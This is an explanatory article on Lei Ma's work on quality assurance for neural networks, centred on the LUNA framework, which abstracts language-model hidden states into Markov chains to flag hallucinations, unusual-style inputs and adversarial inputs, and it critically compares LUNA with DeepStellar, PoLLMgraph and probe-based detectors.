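# Lei Ma's work on the trustworthiness of large language models: LUNA and related studies

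## From testing neural networks to testing language models

Lei Ma is a computer scientist who works on quality assurance for artificial intelligence, which involves finding where and why AI systems fail and how to repair them. He is an associate professor at the University of Tokyo and also has a part-time post at the University of Alberta in Canada. Much of his research concerns neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from large arrays of numbers adjusted during training. He treats them as a software engineer would treat any program that people depend on.

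*LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023), for which Ma is the corresponding author, applied this approach to large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LUNA records the numbers that a language model computes internally while it produces an answer, condenses them into a much smaller model, and uses that model to flag answers that are probably wrong. Recording those numbers takes effort and privileged access, so how useful LUNA is in practice depends on whether its flags are better than those from methods that require less of both.

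### Career

Ma earned his first degree at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2009 and his doctorate at the University of Tokyo in 2014. He then held research fellowships in Japan and a post at the Harbin Institute of Technology, according to *Lei Ma*, a profile by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). According to the University of Tokyo, he moved to Kyushu University in January 2019, to Alberta in April 2021, and back to Tokyo in April 2023. The Alberta post came with a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, an appointment under Canada's national AI strategy. CIFAR's *Lei Ma* describes research on detecting, locating and repairing faults in single models and in whole systems such as self-driving cars. Future Energy Systems' *Ma, Lei* lists him as a member of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international standards committee for AI.

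### His case for quality assurance

Ma explained his reasons in an early paper, *Secure Deep Learning Engineering* (2018). He, Juefei-Xu and colleagues surveyed 223 publications on the quality, security and interpretation of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. They concluded that developers of deep learning systems lacked systematic engineering guidance, quality standards and mature tools.

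Their explanation starts with how the software is made. A programmer writes the rules of an ordinary program, and a tester can trace a wrong result back to a line of code. A deep learning developer supplies examples and a network design, and training fills in the decision logic as matrices that people can't interpret. This difference affects every later stage of development. A requirement becomes a statistical target, such as a level of accuracy, instead of a rule that the program either obeys or breaks. When training goes wrong, the cause may lie in the network design, the training program or the hardware, and the developer sees little more than a curve of errors. Shrinking a finished network to fit on a phone can also introduce defects.

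AI researchers mostly measured accuracy on held-out data. Ma and colleagues also wanted tests of robustness, efficiency and hidden defects, but they conceded that nobody yet knew which testing criteria would justify confidence in a network.

Six years later, Ma made much the same complaint in the abstract of his 2024 keynote at ICEA, a computing conference (ICEA, *Keynote Speech Information*). He writes that the rapid evolution of AI systems "often proceeds without comprehensive quality assurance and engineering support". He sees gaps in the integration of standards for quality, reliability and safety, and in mature tools that give developers systematic and explainable feedback. The abstract states his position but offers no measurements.

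In *Trustworthy Machine Learning System Engineering Techniques for Practical Applications*, Arcaini, Jin and Ma (2024) report on an October meeting they organised in Japan. They accept that some misbehaviour is inevitable in a machine-learning system. They therefore say that engineers should rank requirements by the hazard that violating them would create, and use the ranking to guide training, testing and debugging. Their long-term goal is "Engineerable AI", meaning machine-learning software that people can develop and maintain as methodically as ordinary software.

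Ma has since applied the same argument to newer systems. He co-organised a November 2025 meeting on foundation models, the large models that many applications are built on. The National Institute of Informatics' *Engineering Trustworthy Foundation Models* lists false output and uncertainty measurement among its topics. He also gave a talk on AI agents in September 2025.

### Reading a network as a state machine

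If some errors will always remain, a tool that catches them while the system runs is useful. One way to build such a tool borrows from the analysis of ordinary software. Engineers often describe a program as a state machine, which lists the conditions the program can be in and the moves between them. A ticket machine, for instance, can be waiting, taking payment or printing. A neural network has no such list, but researchers can make one by recording the network's internal numbers as it runs, grouping similar recordings, and treating each group as a state.

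The idea of dividing a network's internal states into a grid predates Ma's work. Omlin and Giles did this with small networks in 1996. Du, Xie and colleagues tried a version on a speech-to-text system in *DeepCruiser* (2018), then applied the idea to networks with up to 123 million parameters in *DeepStellar* (2019). Ma was one of two corresponding authors on *DeepStellar*.

DeepStellar analyses recurrent neural networks, a design then common in speech recognition. A recurrent network takes in a sequence piece by piece. At each step it combines the new piece with a vector (a list of numbers) left over from the previous step, then produces an output and an updated vector. This vector is the hidden state:

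(next hidden state, output) = f(current hidden state, input)

Whatever the network retains from earlier in the sequence is in the current hidden state.

Du and colleagues ran training data through a trained network and recorded the hidden state at every step, producing a sequence of states, or trace, for each input. In the larger of their two speech recognisers, each hidden state held 4,096 numbers. They compressed these with principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions in which the data vary most, and then divided each direction into equal intervals. Three directions with ten intervals each make a grid of 1,000 cells, and all hidden states that fall into the same cell count as one abstract state. The training recordings reached 595 of those cells.

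The last step is to calculate the probability of moving from one cell to another. For cells A and B, this is the number of recorded moves from A to B divided by the number of all recorded moves out of A. If four moves leave A and one of them ends in B, the probability is 1/4. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. These probabilities depend only on the present state, not on earlier ones.

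Du and colleagues used the grid to compare the traces of two inputs. They divided the number of cells that both traces visit by the number that at least one of them visits, and did the same for moves between cells. Recordings of "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature" scored 0.71 for cells and 0.64 for moves.

They used these scores to detect adversarial inputs, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. For example, an attacker might alter a voice recording so that it sounds unchanged to a listener but the software transcribes a command the attacker chose. To check a recording, DeepStellar takes the network's transcript, has a text-to-speech program read it aloud, and feeds the new audio to the network. The two traces should overlap a good deal if the original recording was unaltered, and less if it was an attack. A simple classifier, fitted to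 known examples, uses the overlap to decide which it was.

The test set for speech held 300 ordinary recordings and 300 attacks, and the attacks aimed at three commands that the classifier had not met in training. Du and colleagues measured success by AUC: the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUC concerns ranking only, so it does not settle how many false alarms a user would face at a particular cut-off. These are some of the results that Du and colleagues reported for speech:

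| Grid (directions × intervals) | Cells reached in training | AUC from shared cells | AUC from shared moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 26 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 2 × 20 | 325 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 3 × 10 | 595 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 3 × 20 | 3,811 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 3 × 40 | 26,154 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 × 40 | 15,804,002 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The detector worked well on some grids and no better than chance on others, probably because very large cells don't separate unaltered recordings from manipulated ones, while with very small cells even two unaltered recordings have almost nothing in common. The choice of grid mattered less for networks that recognise handwritten digits. For one of them, the AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.97 across all thirteen grids and three attack tools.

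The "97% accuracy" in the paper's abstract is the best AUC from the digit experiments, and AUC is not the same as accuracy. Someone who had to fix the grid in advance could do much worse. Du and colleagues also didn't run any other detector on the same inputs. They mention methods that use only a network's output probabilities and note that these work only for classification, which rules them out for speech transcripts. But digit recognition is classification, so these methods, which need less computation, would have made a fair comparison there.

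Du and colleagues also used the grid to generate tests. Software testers measure coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests have run, and Du and colleagues defined an equivalent for cells and moves. Their tool randomly altered images of digits and kept any altered image that reached a new cell as a starting point for further changes. In six hours it found about 87,600 images that one network misread, compared with about 2,200 from unguided random changes. For a second network, the counts were about 69,800 and 19,700. Guiding the search by new moves instead of new cells gave higher coverage but found only about half as many errors, so coverage was at best a rough guide to finding errors.

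### What changes with a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and starts again. Song and colleagues give the example, from 2023, of a model asked for the name of the US president: it produces "Joe", then "Biden" given that "Joe" is already there, then a marker that ends the answer. If y₀ is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

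p(y₁, …, y_T) = p(y₁ | y₀) × p(y₂ | y₀, y₁) × … × p(y_T | y₀, …, y_T₋₁)

Each factor depends on everything before it, which is hard to represent with a Markov chain. In a recurrent network, the current hidden state contains everything the network has retained, although the grid then loses some of the detail. Language models of the kind LUNA analyses instead use self-attention, which relates each token to the others in the text. In "A baby sat on the chair", the computation for "sat" draws heavily on "baby". A language model's hidden state is the vector that a layer computes for each token, and the next token depends on the vectors of many earlier tokens as well as the latest one. A chain based only on the present state omits the influence of those earlier vectors.

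The vectors are also far bigger. Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 numbers per token. That is 32 times the largest hidden state in the DeepStellar experiments, and an answer may be hundreds of tokens long.

Errors are also harder to define for a language model than for a digit recogniser, which gives one label that is either right or wrong. The quality of a written answer depends on its structure and meaning as a whole, and an answer can be false even though every token in it was a plausible continuation. The answer can also be about almost any topic. DeepStellar built its grid from the network's own training data, but a language model's training data are usually secret or too large to run through again, so an analyst has to choose other texts and record how the model processes them.

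Song and colleagues treated it as an open question whether the older technique would work for language models. They asked whether a model's hidden states reveal much about its behaviour, and how far a Markov chain can help to explain that behaviour.

### Failures to detect, and the access a detector needs

One of the three problems LUNA checks for is hallucination, which is output that is false or unsupported but stated as fact. Some hallucinations contradict known facts, as when a user asks a model whether it has human qualities and it answers "Indeed, I do". Others cannot be checked against available information, such as a definite prediction that the NASDAQ share index will rise tomorrow. In their experiments, Song and colleagues also count program code that fails and incorrect summaries of code as hallucinations.

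An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data used to fit the model or the detector. Networks can give wrong answers with high confidence on such inputs. A detector scores each input for familiarity and rejects those below a threshold. Unfamiliar inputs are hard to identify for language models because so few people know what was in the training data. One workaround is to use texts written after the training cutoff, but newer models soon make such a collection obsolete. Song and colleagues instead changed the style of the text, for example by rewriting modern English in the style of Shakespeare.

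Adversarial inputs take a different form in text than in images or sound. An attacker can change a pixel or a sound wave by a tiny amount, but a word either changes or stays the same. With text, attackers therefore swap words or rewrite sentences, trying to change the model's answer while keeping the meaning.

Detectors also differ in how much access to the model they need. A white-box method reads the model's internals, such as its hidden states. A grey-box method uses only the probabilities the model assigns to its output tokens, and a black-box method uses only the text. LUNA is a white-box method, so Song and colleagues could test it only on models whose internals are open to outsiders. A customer of a closed commercial model can compare several answers to the same question, or check the token probabilities if the provider supplies them, but cannot run LUNA.

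## How LUNA builds a simplified model of hidden states

LUNA has seven authors, with Da Song and Xuan Xie of the University of Alberta listed first and Lei Ma last. The group posted a first version in October 2023, with experiments on one language model, Alpaca-7B. A longer version followed in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in 2024, with two more models (Llama2-7B and CodeLlama-13B) and four programming tasks. All three models date from 2023. The group presented the paper in April 2025 at ICSE, a software engineering conference, in Ottawa.

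The group calls the small model that LUNA fits to the recorded hidden states an abstract model.

### From recordings to a Markov chain

LUNA records the outputs of the language model's layers. Llama-7B's 32 layers output a total of 131,072 numbers for every token, so a 50-token answer produces a trace of 50 vectors of that length. Song and colleagues describe the method with all 32 layers, but in their appendix they treat 4,096 numbers, the output of a single layer, as the full size for Llama2-7B. Some or all of the experiments may therefore have used only one layer.

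As in DeepStellar, principal component analysis then shortens each vector, here to k numbers, one for each direction kept. The analysis doesn't use information about which answers were true, so it could discard a direction along which the vectors vary little but which separates true answers from false ones. In practice the loss seems small. When Song and colleagues varied k, keeping ten directions worked about as well as using the full vector, and results were clearly worse only when they kept a single direction.

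LUNA then sorts the shortened vectors into abstract states, either with a grid or by clustering. A grid with m intervals in each of k directions has m^k cells. With ten directions and fifteen intervals in each, the grid has about 577 billion cells, nearly all of them empty, because it divides the whole space evenly whether or not any vectors fall there.

Clustering forms groups around the recorded vectors. The KMeans algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until little changes. A Gaussian mixture model treats the vectors as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds and assigns each vector to the cloud it most probably came from. With clustering, Song and colleagues could keep far more directions, between 512 and 2,048, and still have only 200 to 600 abstract states.

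With a grid, LUNA can also treat two or three consecutive tokens as one unit. With pairs, the trace A, A, B becomes AA, AB. Each state then includes a little of the recent past, but there are many more possible states.

Once every token has an abstract state, LUNA builds a Markov chain by calculating transition probabilities from counts of moves between states, as DeepStellar did. LUNA can also fit a hidden Markov model (HMM), which assumes that a second set of unobserved states produces the trace. Each unobserved state emits abstract states with fixed probabilities. These unobserved states are not the language model's hidden states.

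The Baum-Welch algorithm fits the HMM to the recorded traces. It starts with guessed probabilities and uses them to estimate how likely each unobserved state was at each point in the traces. It then recalculates the probabilities from those estimates and repeats both steps to make the traces more likely under the model.

### Scoring an answer

A chain alone describes how the hidden states move, but not whether the answers were good. To add this information, LUNA assigns each abstract state or transition a number for how well the language model meets a chosen requirement. Song and colleagues call this semantics binding.

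For hallucination, the requirement is truthfulness and the number belongs to the state. Each answer in the fitting data has a truth label, and every token in the answer inherits it. The score of an abstract state is the average label of all the recorded tokens in it:

θ(s) = sum of the labels of the tokens in s ÷ number of tokens in s

To score a new answer, LUNA compresses its hidden states in the same way, finds the abstract state for each token and averages the scores along the trace:

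score = [θ(s₁) + θ(s₂) + … + θ(sₙ)] ÷ n

A low score marks the answer as suspicious. To detect out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs, LUNA averages transition probabilities instead. The reasoning is that a transition that was rare in the fitting data suggests an unfamiliar or manipulated input.

An invented example with three abstract states makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose that two true answers followed the traces AAB and ABB, and two false answers followed ACC and BCC. With a label of 1 for true and 0 for false, the states score as follows:

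| State | Tokens in true answers | Tokens in false answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A new answer with the trace ABCC scores (0.75 + 0.75 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.375, and one with the trace AAB scores 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.5, a user would flag ABCC and accept AAB. Song and colleagues use AUC to measure how well the scores rank good cases above bad ones. They do not set a cut-off, so anyone deploying LUNA would have to choose one for the task.

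The same four traces also give the transition probabilities. Of the four moves out of A, one goes back to A, two go to B and one goes to C, so the probabilities are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Half of the moves out of B lead back to B and half lead to C, and every move out of C leads back to C. The transition probabilities average 0.67 for ABCC and 0.375 for AAB, so ABCC looks more familiar even though it has the worse truth score. A score for one requirement can't be used as a score for another, because a common misconception can be very familiar to a language model.

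Oddly, the order of the states does not affect the truth score, so ABCC and CCBA both score 0.375. With a plain Markov chain and one token per state, LUNA's hallucination score does not use the transition probabilities, and the abstract model works as a lookup table of scored groups.

An average that ignores order can still be useful, because self-attention draws on the earlier text to compute each token's hidden state. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) gives this reason for using as a baseline a simple detector that judges each token separately. *PoLLMgraph* (2024), a separate method that also models a language model's internal states, detects hallucinations from the transitions between them.

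### Examples from the LUNA experiments

Song and colleagues illustrate the truth score with the question "Which is denser, water vapor or air?" The language model answered that water vapour is denser, which is false at equal temperature and pressure. The trace begins with states 199 and 5, which score 0.12 and 0.23, and ends with states 159 and 4, which score 0.01 and 0.15. The whole answer scores 0.04. The lowest state score, 0.01, falls on the word "denser", and they identify this as the point where the model's behaviour became abnormal.

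The example's arithmetic is a little hard to follow. The four printed scores add up to 0.51, so an average of 0.04 would require about a dozen tokens, with almost all the others scoring zero. That is a lot of tokens for a six-word answer, so the example is best read as an illustration of the procedure.

The LUNA website gives concrete examples of the other two problems. In one, the language model has to classify the sentiment of an ordinary sentence. When the sentence is rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, the trace ends in a different state and the score is 0.34, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary sentence.

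The adversarial example alters a passage about Zond 5, the Soviet spacecraft that carried animals around the Moon in 1968. It replaces ordinary words with strange ones, so that the Soviets "might presently ingeminate the exploit" with a human crew. The original passage scores 0.5 and the altered one 0.31. A cut-off of 0.6 would separate the two sentiment sentences correctly but would also flag the original Zond 5 passage, so a cut-off that suits one task may not suit another.

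### Choosing among 180 versions

Every stage of the process involves a choice, and Song and colleagues tested 180 combinations, which took more than 1,400 hours of computing time:

| Grouping | Type of model | Directions kept | Size | Other choices | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Markov chain | 3, 5 or 10 | 5, 10 or 15 intervals per direction | 1, 2 or 3 tokens per state | 27 |
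| Grid | HMM | 3, 5 or 10 | 5, 10 or 15 intervals per direction | 1, 2 or 3 tokens per state; 100, 200 or 400 unobserved states | 81 |
| Clusters | Markov chain | 512, 1,024 or 2,048 | 200, 400 or 600 clusters | KMeans or Gaussian mixture | 18 |
| Clusters | HMM | 512, 1,024 or 2,048 | 200, 400 or 600 clusters | KMeans or Gaussian mixture; 100, 200 or 400 unobserved states | 54 |

Song and colleagues propose twelve quality metrics for choosing an abstract model. Six concern the model itself, such as its size and how well it fits the data, and the other six concern the numbers that semantics binding attaches to it.

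Succinctness is the number of abstract states divided by the number of recorded hidden states. The invented example has three abstract states for twelve tokens, so its succinctness is 0.25. Lower values mean more compression, but a model with only one state is useless because it treats every token alike.

Coverage measures how much of the test data falls outside the abstract model. It is the number of unseen states or transitions in the test data divided by the number in the abstract model. Lower coverage is better, unlike in software testing. When the abstract states are clusters, a new hidden state counts as unseen if it lies further from the cluster centres than any hidden state recorded in the fitting data.

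Perplexity measures how surprising a sequence is under a probability model. If the N steps of a sequence have probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = [1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)]^(1/N)

In the invented example, the two moves in AAB have probabilities 0.25 and 0.5, so the perplexity is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. LUNA's metric is the gap between the perplexities of normal and abnormal data, and a larger gap suggests that the abstract model can be used to distinguish the two kinds of data.

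Preciseness compares the abstract model's scores for new traces with their actual labels. For example, if a new answer has the trace AAB, its score is 0.75. If the answer is true, its label is 1, so the difference is 0.25. Song and colleagues define preciseness using the average of these differences, which would make lower values better, but they state that higher values are better. They presumably reversed the scale for the values they report.

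To find out which metrics are useful, Song and colleagues calculated each one's correlation with AUC across the different settings, for ten pairings of a task with a language model. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 for preciseness and from 0.37 to 0.90 for perplexity, apart from one perplexity pairing at −0.08. Succinctness and coverage correlated positively with AUC on some tasks and negatively on others.

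Song and colleagues therefore advise users to find the metrics that correlate well with AUC and rank the possible settings by them. But calculating preciseness requires labelled test data, and anyone who has such data can calculate AUC directly. Calculating the perplexity gap also requires knowing which inputs are abnormal. Succinctness and coverage can be calculated without labels, but their correlations with AUC are inconsistent.

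Ranking the settings by a selection of metrics found the best available one for all four programming tasks. But Song and colleagues chose those metrics after seeing how they related to AUC on the same tasks, so the result does not show that the approach would work on a new task.

### Weights and labels

LUNA is a white-box method, so outsiders can use it only on models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers produced by training and run the model. The abstract model is specific to the language model it was fitted on. Hidden states have 4,096 numbers per layer in Llama2-7B and 5,120 in CodeLlama-13B, and even two models of equal size would arrange their hidden states differently. A user who switches to another language model has to record new traces and build a new abstract model.

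The detector in *Grounding Probes* (2026) avoids the first requirement. It feeds a finished answer to a second, open model and reads that model's hidden states, so it can check text from a closed system. It averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens and passes the result to a simple classifier. These hidden states reflect how the second model processes the text, whereas LUNA examines the computation that produced the text.

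The need for labels is harder to avoid. For truthfulness, Song and colleagues used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions on subjects that tend to prompt false answers, such as common misconceptions. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the purpose estimated how likely each answer was to be true, so any errors it made affect LUNA's state scores. The scores also depend on the subjects covered, since a state can score badly just because the fitting data contained many false answers on one topic.

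Detecting unfamiliar and adversarial inputs requires less labelling, because LUNA calculates transition probabilities by counting. The user still needs ordinary inputs to define what is familiar, and known bad cases to choose a setting and a cut-off. For unfamiliar style, Song and colleagues had 873 ordinary sentences and 8,730 rewritten ones.

### "Universal" and "human-interpretable"

Song and colleagues call LUNA a universal framework, and its procedure is universal in that the same steps of recording, compressing, grouping, counting and scoring can be used for different language models and requirements. It does not produce a single detector for every kind of failure. Each requirement needs its own data and numbers, and the best settings vary by task.

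In *ReGA*, Wei, Wu and Sun (2025) of Peking University use a similar Markov chain to detect harmful requests and answers. They argue that LUNA's generality is a drawback because the space of hidden states is too large for one general abstraction to serve every purpose, and that LUNA needs hundreds to millions of abstract states to be effective. They also think LUNA is weaker on safety because nothing in its construction is specific to safety.

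Wei and colleagues instead restrict the data before grouping it. They record the middle layer of a language model on a collection of safe and harmful texts, and keep between 8 and 64 directions in which those recordings vary most. They then cluster the shortened vectors and build the chain. The complaint about the number of states applies mainly to LUNA's grids, since its clustered versions use at most 600. The objection to its general-purpose groups is more serious, because LUNA forms its abstract states before it uses the truth labels. If true and false answers fall into the same groups, later averaging cannot separate them.

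The claim that LUNA is human-interpretable is based on examples such as the one about water vapour, where a person can follow the trace, see that the score drops at "denser" and check that word first. This is more informative than a single score for the whole answer. But the low score means only that similar hidden states occurred mostly in false answers. It doesn't explain the error, and "state 159" is just the name of a group of vectors that nobody has described. Because every token in a false answer gets the answer's label, the method also has no direct evidence about which word was wrong.

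Song and colleagues did not test whether people understand the traces or make better decisions with them. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) shows one way to test interpretability. It sorts a model's internal states into 64 clusters, merges them into 12 groups and names them in a separate step. One language model then describes the course of the reasoning from the full text of a response, and another describes it from the sequence of codes alone. The closer the second description is to the first, the more interpretable the codes are.

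*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) uses KMeans and counted transitions, much as LUNA does, in a controlled setting where the experimenters know the four true states. Even there, they needed labels to match the clusters to the states.

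## How well hidden-state models detect errors

### LUNA's results

Song and colleagues tested LUNA on seven datasets. They used Alpaca-7B and Llama2-7B for the language tasks: the TruthfulQA questions, the sentences rewritten in unusual styles, and AdvGLUE++, which has 11,484 items made with five methods of attacking a text by changing words. They used CodeLlama-13B for the programming tasks. It wrote Python programs for the 164 problems in HumanEval and the 399 in MBPP, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test. It also summarised Java code for TL-CodeSum and CodeSearchNet, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each summary was accurate and relevant.

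Song and colleagues first checked whether transition probabilities differ between normal and abnormal cases. A setting passed if a Mann-Whitney test, which compares two sets of numbers by rank, gave a p-value below 0.05. If the two kinds of case were really alike, a difference that large would turn up less than 5% of the time. They then reported AUC for the settings that passed:

| Task | Language model | Settings that passed | Mean AUC | Best AUC |
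|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual style | Alpaca-7B | 51% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Unusual style | Llama2-7B | 50% | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial inputs | Alpaca-7B | 51% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial inputs | Llama2-7B | 51% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| TruthfulQA | Alpaca-7B | 20% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama2-7B | 33% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama-13B | 64% | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| MBPP | CodeLlama-13B | 49% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
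| CodeSearchNet | CodeLlama-13B | 36% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| TL-CodeSum | CodeLlama-13B | 35% | 0.70 | 0.74 |

About 5% of settings would pass by chance alone, so the hidden states do carry some information about errors. But a setting can pass without being useful, because with enough data the test detects even tiny differences. For TL-CodeSum, one randomly chosen setting had a p-value of about 10⁻⁴¹, yet normal and abnormal cases looked much alike in Song and colleagues' plot. The AUC figures are more informative. At the mean AUC of 0.67, a typical passing setting ranks a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one about two times in three.

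For every task, the five best settings all used Markov chains rather than HMMs. All five used grids for adversarial inputs and clusters for HumanEval. On TruthfulQA with Alpaca, a grid of 125 cells did as well as 600 clusters. Adding states helped only up to a point. AUC peaked at around 1,000 states with clusters and eventually fell to 0.5 with grids, much as it had in DeepStellar.

### Problems with these results

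The means include only the settings that passed the significance test. For TruthfulQA with Alpaca, 20% of the 180 settings passed, so the mean of 0.67 covers 36 settings and excludes the other 144. For unusual styles and adversarial inputs, this screening is nearly circular, because the test and the detection score both use the transition probabilities of the test inputs. Someone who picked a setting at random for those tasks should expect a score below the mean.

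The best scores, by contrast, tend to be too high, because each is the highest from dozens of settings. The best HumanEval score, 0.90, is about five standard deviations above the mean for that task, and with only 164 problems in the dataset, chance can affect the scores considerably. Choosing the setting on one part of the data and scoring it on another would give a fairer estimate.

Song and colleagues also didn't run any rival detector, though they discuss two from 2023. SAPLMA, by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, trains a small neural network to classify a statement as true or false from a hidden state. Inference-time intervention (ITI), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, shifts a model's internal values in a direction associated with truth as the model writes, and ITI's classifier can also serve as a detector.

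Ma and colleagues conclude that LUNA surpasses both rival methods because it covers more kinds of failure and can inspect an answer word by word. LUNA does cover more kinds, since neither rival addresses adversarial inputs or code. But they could have compared it directly with SAPLMA on TruthfulQA, which calls for the same true-or-false judgement that SAPLMA makes. The word-by-word advantage is doubtful, since SAPLMA needs only one hidden state and a developer could run it after every token.

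### PoLLMgraph

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) did run that comparison, in *PoLLMgraph*. Derui Zhu, who also worked on LUNA, led the work with Dingfan Chen, and Ma is a co-author. Their method compresses hidden states and groups them (into 250 abstract states by default) much as LUNA does, but it uses the truth labels differently.

The simpler version fits one Markov chain to hallucinated answers and another to true ones. If o₁ to o_n are the abstract states of a new answer and y is the label, each chain gives

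Pr(o₁, …, o_n, y) = Pr(y) × Pr(o₁ | y) × Pr(o₂ | o₁, y) × … × Pr(o_n | o_n₋₁, y)

The detector then compares the results for "hallucinated" and "true". Its score depends on the order of the states, unlike LUNA's truth score.

The other version fits a single HMM with 100 unobserved states to all the answers. The Viterbi algorithm then finds the most probable path through these states for each labelled answer. Counting how often each state appears in hallucinated and in true answers gives Pr(s | y), the probability of state s given label y.

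Zhu and colleagues tested both versions on answers from four models with 13 billion parameters (Llama, Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama2), using TruthfulQA and HaluEval, a second set of questions designed to study hallucination. As in LUNA, a fine-tuned GPT-3 model supplied the labels. The ranges cover the four models:

| Detector | Access | AUC on TruthfulQA | AUC on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of token probabilities | Grey-box | 0.52–0.54 | 0.55–0.58 |
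| SelfCheckGPT (compares repeated answers) | Black-box | 0.60–0.65 | 0.62–0.67 |
| Latent Activation (contrasts a statement with its negation) | White-box | 0.59–0.65 | 0.55–0.61 |
| ITI | White-box | 0.62–0.67 | 0.62–0.64 |
| SAPLMA | White-box | 0.64–0.67 | 0.62–0.65 |
| PoLLMgraph, Markov chain | White-box | 0.64–0.73 | 0.62–0.69 |
| PoLLMgraph, HMM | White-box | 0.83–0.88 | 0.71–0.75 |

The HMM's lead on TruthfulQA is large, and it needed only 82 labelled records, a tenth of the dataset. That small number also works against the rivals, because SAPLMA has to fit a neural network to thousands of inputs. When Zhu and colleagues used 75% of the data for fitting, with Alpaca, the three white-box rivals rose to between 0.77 and 0.84 and the HMM reached 0.89. So much of the gap reflects how well each method copes with few labels. (The comparison has a small flaw: the rivals' scores at 10% match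 those given elsewhere for Llama, not Alpaca.)

Zhu and colleagues see a general trend for white-box methods to beat black-box ones, but their appendix includes an exception. Reverse validation, a black-box method from 2023, scored 0.69 to 0.76 on answers from the same four models, which is better than all three competing white-box methods and about level with PoLLMgraph's Markov chain. It also scored 0.76 on answers from GPT-4, a closed model.

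PoLLMgraph's score depends heavily on whether it was fitted to similar subject matter. The 82 records came from all of TruthfulQA's question categories. When Zhu and colleagues drew them from a quarter of the categories, the HMM's AUC fell to between 0.71 and 0.74. In a harder test, they fitted it to subjects such as law, health and history and tested it on categories such as misconceptions and misquotations, and its AUC averaged about 0.7. They didn't run the rival methods on these splits, but they did compare them across datasets. When fitted to HaluEval and tested on TruthfulQA, the HMM scored 0.74 to 0.77 and the rival white-box methods scored 0.57 to 0.63.

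The detector flagged true answers about Napoleon's height and about eating watermelon seeds, but accepted the false statement that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. Zhu and colleagues suspect that unusual combinations of words cause the detector to flag an answer. If so, false claims that are common online would be especially hard for it to catch.

### Does the order of the states matter?

Zhu and colleagues attribute PoLLMgraph's success to the way it follows a model's states over time. The formula for the HMM's final score doesn't support this. In full, the score adds up the probabilities of every possible path through the unobserved states, and each step of a path includes Pr(s_t | s_t₋₁, y), the probability of a state given the one before it. To simplify the calculation, Zhu and colleagues replace this term with Pr(s_t | y), which no longer refers to the previous state. The sum over paths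 then splits into a separate sum for each token:

score(y) = Pr(y) × g(o₁, y) × g(o₂, y) × … × g(o_n, y)

g(o, y) = the sum, over all unobserved states s, of Pr(s | y) × Pr(o | s)

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the score depends on which abstract states occur and how often, but not on their sequence.

Suppose there are two unobserved states. In hallucinated answers, 80% of tokens come from the first state and 20% from the second, and in true answers the proportions are reversed. The first state emits abstract state C with probability 0.5, and the second with probability 0.1. Then g(C, hallucinated) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, and g(C, true) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. Each C in an answer therefore multiplies the odds of hallucination by 0.42 ÷ 0.18, or about 2.3, regardless of its position.

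Order still influences the HMM indirectly, because the algorithms that fit it and label its states use transitions. But PoLLMgraph's Markov chain, which uses order directly in its score, does clearly worse than the HMM.

This conflicts with LUNA, where HMMs did worse than Markov chains. The two papers differ only on HMMs. Their Markov chain results on TruthfulQA are similar, with LUNA's best settings scoring 0.69 and 0.71, within PoLLMgraph's range of 0.64 to 0.73. Song and colleagues suggest that an HMM does worse because it adds a second layer of states on top of the abstract ones. PoLLMgraph's HMM has the same two layers and does better, so that can't be the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra layer captures varied causes of hallucination. Neither group tested its explanation.

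Another possibility is that the HMM works better when data is scarce. With 250 abstract states, a Markov chain has 62,500 possible transitions for each label. If the 82 answers averaged 50 tokens, they would contain only about 4,000 transitions. The HMM's score needs 100 state probabilities for each label, plus emission probabilities that the HMM learns from all the answers together. This explanation is also untested, but one could check it by fitting a similar model without transitions and seeing whether the AUC drops.

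The best evidence that transitions help comes from a different problem, detecting harmful prompts. Wei and colleagues tested the two parts of their score separately across six language models. State scores alone gave an average AUC of 0.920, transition probabilities alone gave 0.865, and the two together gave 0.975. However, the safe and harmful prompts came from different datasets, so the transitions may partly reflect differences in style. True and false answers to the same kind of question would give a detector fewer stylistic differences to use.

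### Newer detectors and stricter tests

Most later work on hidden states uses probes, which are small classifiers trained directly on a language model's internal values. SAPLMA is an early example. Probes are the obvious alternative to LUNA and PoLLMgraph because they need no abstract states or transition counts. However, two large comparisons from 2026 include neither LUNA nor PoLLMgraph.

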